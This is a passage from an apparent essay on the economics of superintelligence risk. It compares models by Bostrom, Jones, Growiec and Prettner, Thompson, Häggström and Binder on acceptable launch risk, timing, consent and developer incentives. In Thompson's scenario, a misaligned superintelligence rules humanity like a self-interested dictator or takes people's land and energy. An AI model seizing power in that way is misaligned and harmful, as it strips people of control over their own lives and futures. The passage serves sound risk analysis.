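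Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to remove the risk and might give up this kind of AI if some risk remained. As in Jones's model, the conclusion can reverse if well-being has no ceiling, but the planner would still pay a lot to make AI safer.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth explodes only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. If people stay in charge, growth is faster than today but not explosive, and the risk of doom is zero. Jones's figures suggest that keeping people in charge might be worth the slower growth. With a coefficient of 2, growth of 5% a year would provide about 43% of the benefit of infinite consumption, and growth of 10% would provide two thirds. But competition pushes companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI, as Growiec and Prettner stress.

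In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) questions the assumption in both models that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy everything people value. He argues that such a system might behave like a self-interested dictator who leaves subjects enough to stay productive so that he can take more later. In his model, the worst outcome can occur only if the system cares solely about the short term and people can neither punish it nor escape to a rival system.

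If life under such a ruler were half as good as life today, the acceptable risk in the tenfold example would rise from 13% to 23%. Permanent rule of this kind could still count as an existential catastrophe. Thompson's argument also depends on human work being worth something to the AI. If machines do every task better, as Growiec and Prettner assume, the AI might gain more by using people's land and energy for itself.

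### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) favours fairly rapid development. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. A superintelligence might be able to stop ageing.

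He considers only the interests of people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching a superintelligence immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

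The 97% is a break-even point under very simple assumptions, and small changes to them lower it a lot. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, it falls to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are then worth almost nothing today. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, although accepting and refusing give the same expected years of life.

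A more important limitation of the calculation is that it compares launching now with never launching, when people could also wait for safer systems.

### When waiting pays

About one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies during each year of waiting. Suppose that the risk from launching is 20% and that research reduces it by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 18%, so the chance of a successful launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which just offsets the deaths. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's research raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, and waiting is clearly better.

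The next table shows the risk at which waiting should end under Bostrom's model, and how long it would take to reach that risk from three starting points. The waiting times come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
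| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is most beneficial when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily. If research is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Valuing later years less usually lengthens the best wait. A discount rate of 3% a year raises it from nothing to 29 years when the starting risk is 50% and research lowers that risk by 1% a year. A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would also reduce the harm of waiting.

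Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for the first few months and drops to 25% for the following year. Under these assumptions, the best pause before release is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and about 16 months if it is 50%. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly towards a capable system and pausing briefly before releasing it widely.

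He warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, progress might be dangerously sudden when the pause ended. He sees fewer of these problems when a leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. (Anthropic has committed itself to a delay of roughly this kind if it is clearly ahead.)

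He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. That caution is sensible because the best date depends heavily on the initial risk and the rate of safety progress, and nobody has measured either.

### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom also counted people who don't exist yet but reached a very different conclusion. His summary is that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk. If civilisation could last a billion equally valuable years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of the total value, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million years.

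The conclusion is similar if one counts lives. About 620 million people die in ten years. Häggström mentions Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If all lives count equally, a ten-year delay only has to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 16 million to be worthwhile. Even if saving a person now counts for 20 times as much, because that person could live for 1,400 years instead of 70, a reduction of about 1 in 800,000 is enough.

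This doesn't mean waiting forever, because other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could end humanity in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might prevent them. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the risk of launching. In his model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion that a year of other dangers would lower it. If the other dangers have a combined 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and research reduces the AI risk by a tenth each year, the planner should wait until the AI risk is about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months when only people alive today count.

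People who care only about those alive today and people who also care about future generations can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree by decades about how long to delay. Most people probably fall in between, but because the number of possible future people is so large, giving them even a small weight favours much longer delays.

### Consent, and who takes the risk

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to an operation, but patients decide about their own operations, while a developer would be risking the lives of 8 billion people, most of whom it had never asked. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He is guessing and cites no survey, but if he is right, a calculation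 based on life expectancy leaves out much of what people want.

The standard for consent is hard to set. In medicine, every patient can refuse treatment, but if everyone on Earth could veto a superintelligence, nobody could ever build one. Häggström accepts that this might be too strict and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper, he argued that such agreement would need well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk was a central issue.

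Supporters of an early launch could reply that a ban also harms people who haven't agreed to it. A dying patient who would gladly accept the risk loses the chance because others prefer to wait. That loss is serious, but the two cases aren't equal, because the patient would die of an existing illness, whereas a failed launch would also kill healthy people who had refused the risk. Even if Bostrom's calculation is right that a launch would raise average life expectancy, it doesn't follow that anyone has the right to make that choice for everyone else.

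The acceptable level of risk also varies between people. In Bostrom's model, if research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it reaches 13%. In Jones's model, with a coefficient of 2, a person who consumes half the average would accept a 26% risk for a tenfold increase, compared with 6% for someone who consumes twice the average. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch.

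This argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits, but the new medicine and income would reach poor people only if somebody provided them. Extinction would kill everyone, so a person whose life wouldn't get any better has no selfish reason to accept any risk.

Developers are in the opposite position, because they would receive much of the benefit but bear little of the expected harm. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected loss to its shareholders' investment is $100 million. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to the world is $8 trillion, or $800 billion if a life is worth a tenth as much. Unless the company's managers look beyond its finances, they will go ahead for a profit that is tiny compared with the expected harm. In his 2025 paper, Jones describes the labs' effects on others as huge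 and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Binder adds that selfish developers would accept larger risks than humanity should, so better safety techniques might tempt them to launch sooner and wouldn't always reduce the total risk.

### The rule for one more system

A developer usually has to decide about one further system, in a world that already has many. Let V be the value of everything that a catastrophe would destroy, b the benefit that the new system adds if nothing goes wrong, and d the risk that it adds. The rule for a single decision becomes

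(1 − d)(V + b) > V.

When d is small, this is almost the same as b > d × V. The system is justified only if its added benefit exceeds its added risk times what would be lost.

If a life is worth $10 million, a system that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk has to provide benefits worth at least $1,000 to every person. One that adds a 1% risk has to provide $100,000 each. These figures leave out future people, and counting them would make V much larger. Comparing risk with benefit also requires an estimate of the benefits, which Anthropic's risk reports, for example, list but don't quantify. If a competitor already offers a nearly identical product, b may be close to zero, however useful the product is.

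Later systems may be worth less than earlier ones, even if all are equally impressive. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for each new system, assuming each one doubles consumption.

| System | Consumption afterwards | Limit with logarithmic utility | Limit with a coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Second | 4 times | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Third | 8 times | 8.6% | 1.8% |
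| Fourth | 16 times | 7.9% | 0.9% |

If each system adds a 2% risk and the coefficient is 2, the planner should build the first two and stop. But a planner who judged a programme of four systems only as a whole might approve it, because it would raise expected well-being from 6.00 without AI to 6.40. Stopping after two would give 6.48. With eight systems, expected well-being would fall to 5.95, lower than with none.

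Benefits don't always shrink in this way. A cure for ageing might need a more capable system than any built so far, so a fifth system could be worth more than the first four together. But once one system has found the cure, later systems can't provide it again. If a new system would fail only in cases where the existing ones would already have caused a catastrophe, the added risk can also be smaller than it looks.

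A system that makes later ones safer can be worth building even if it has no other benefit. If the risk from everything that comes later is R₀ without the new system and R₁ with it, the rule becomes

(1 − d)(1 − R₁)(V + b) > (1 − R₀)V.

Suppose a system for safety research would lower the later risk from 10% to 9%. Even if b is zero, the system is worth running if its own risk is below about 1.1%. Thompson cites a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole. In their model, faster progress can lower total risk by bringing safety sooner.

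Under the same formula, a system is harder to justify if it makes later ones more dangerous, for example by speeding up a race. If it raises the later risk from 10% to 12% and has a 0.1% risk of its own, its benefits must be worth at least 2.4% of everything that a catastrophe would destroy. Almost all of that 2.4% comes from the increase in later risk, which a test of the system by itself would not measure. The two examples' estimates of the later risk differ by only three percentage points, far less than the differences between the forecasts in earlier sections.
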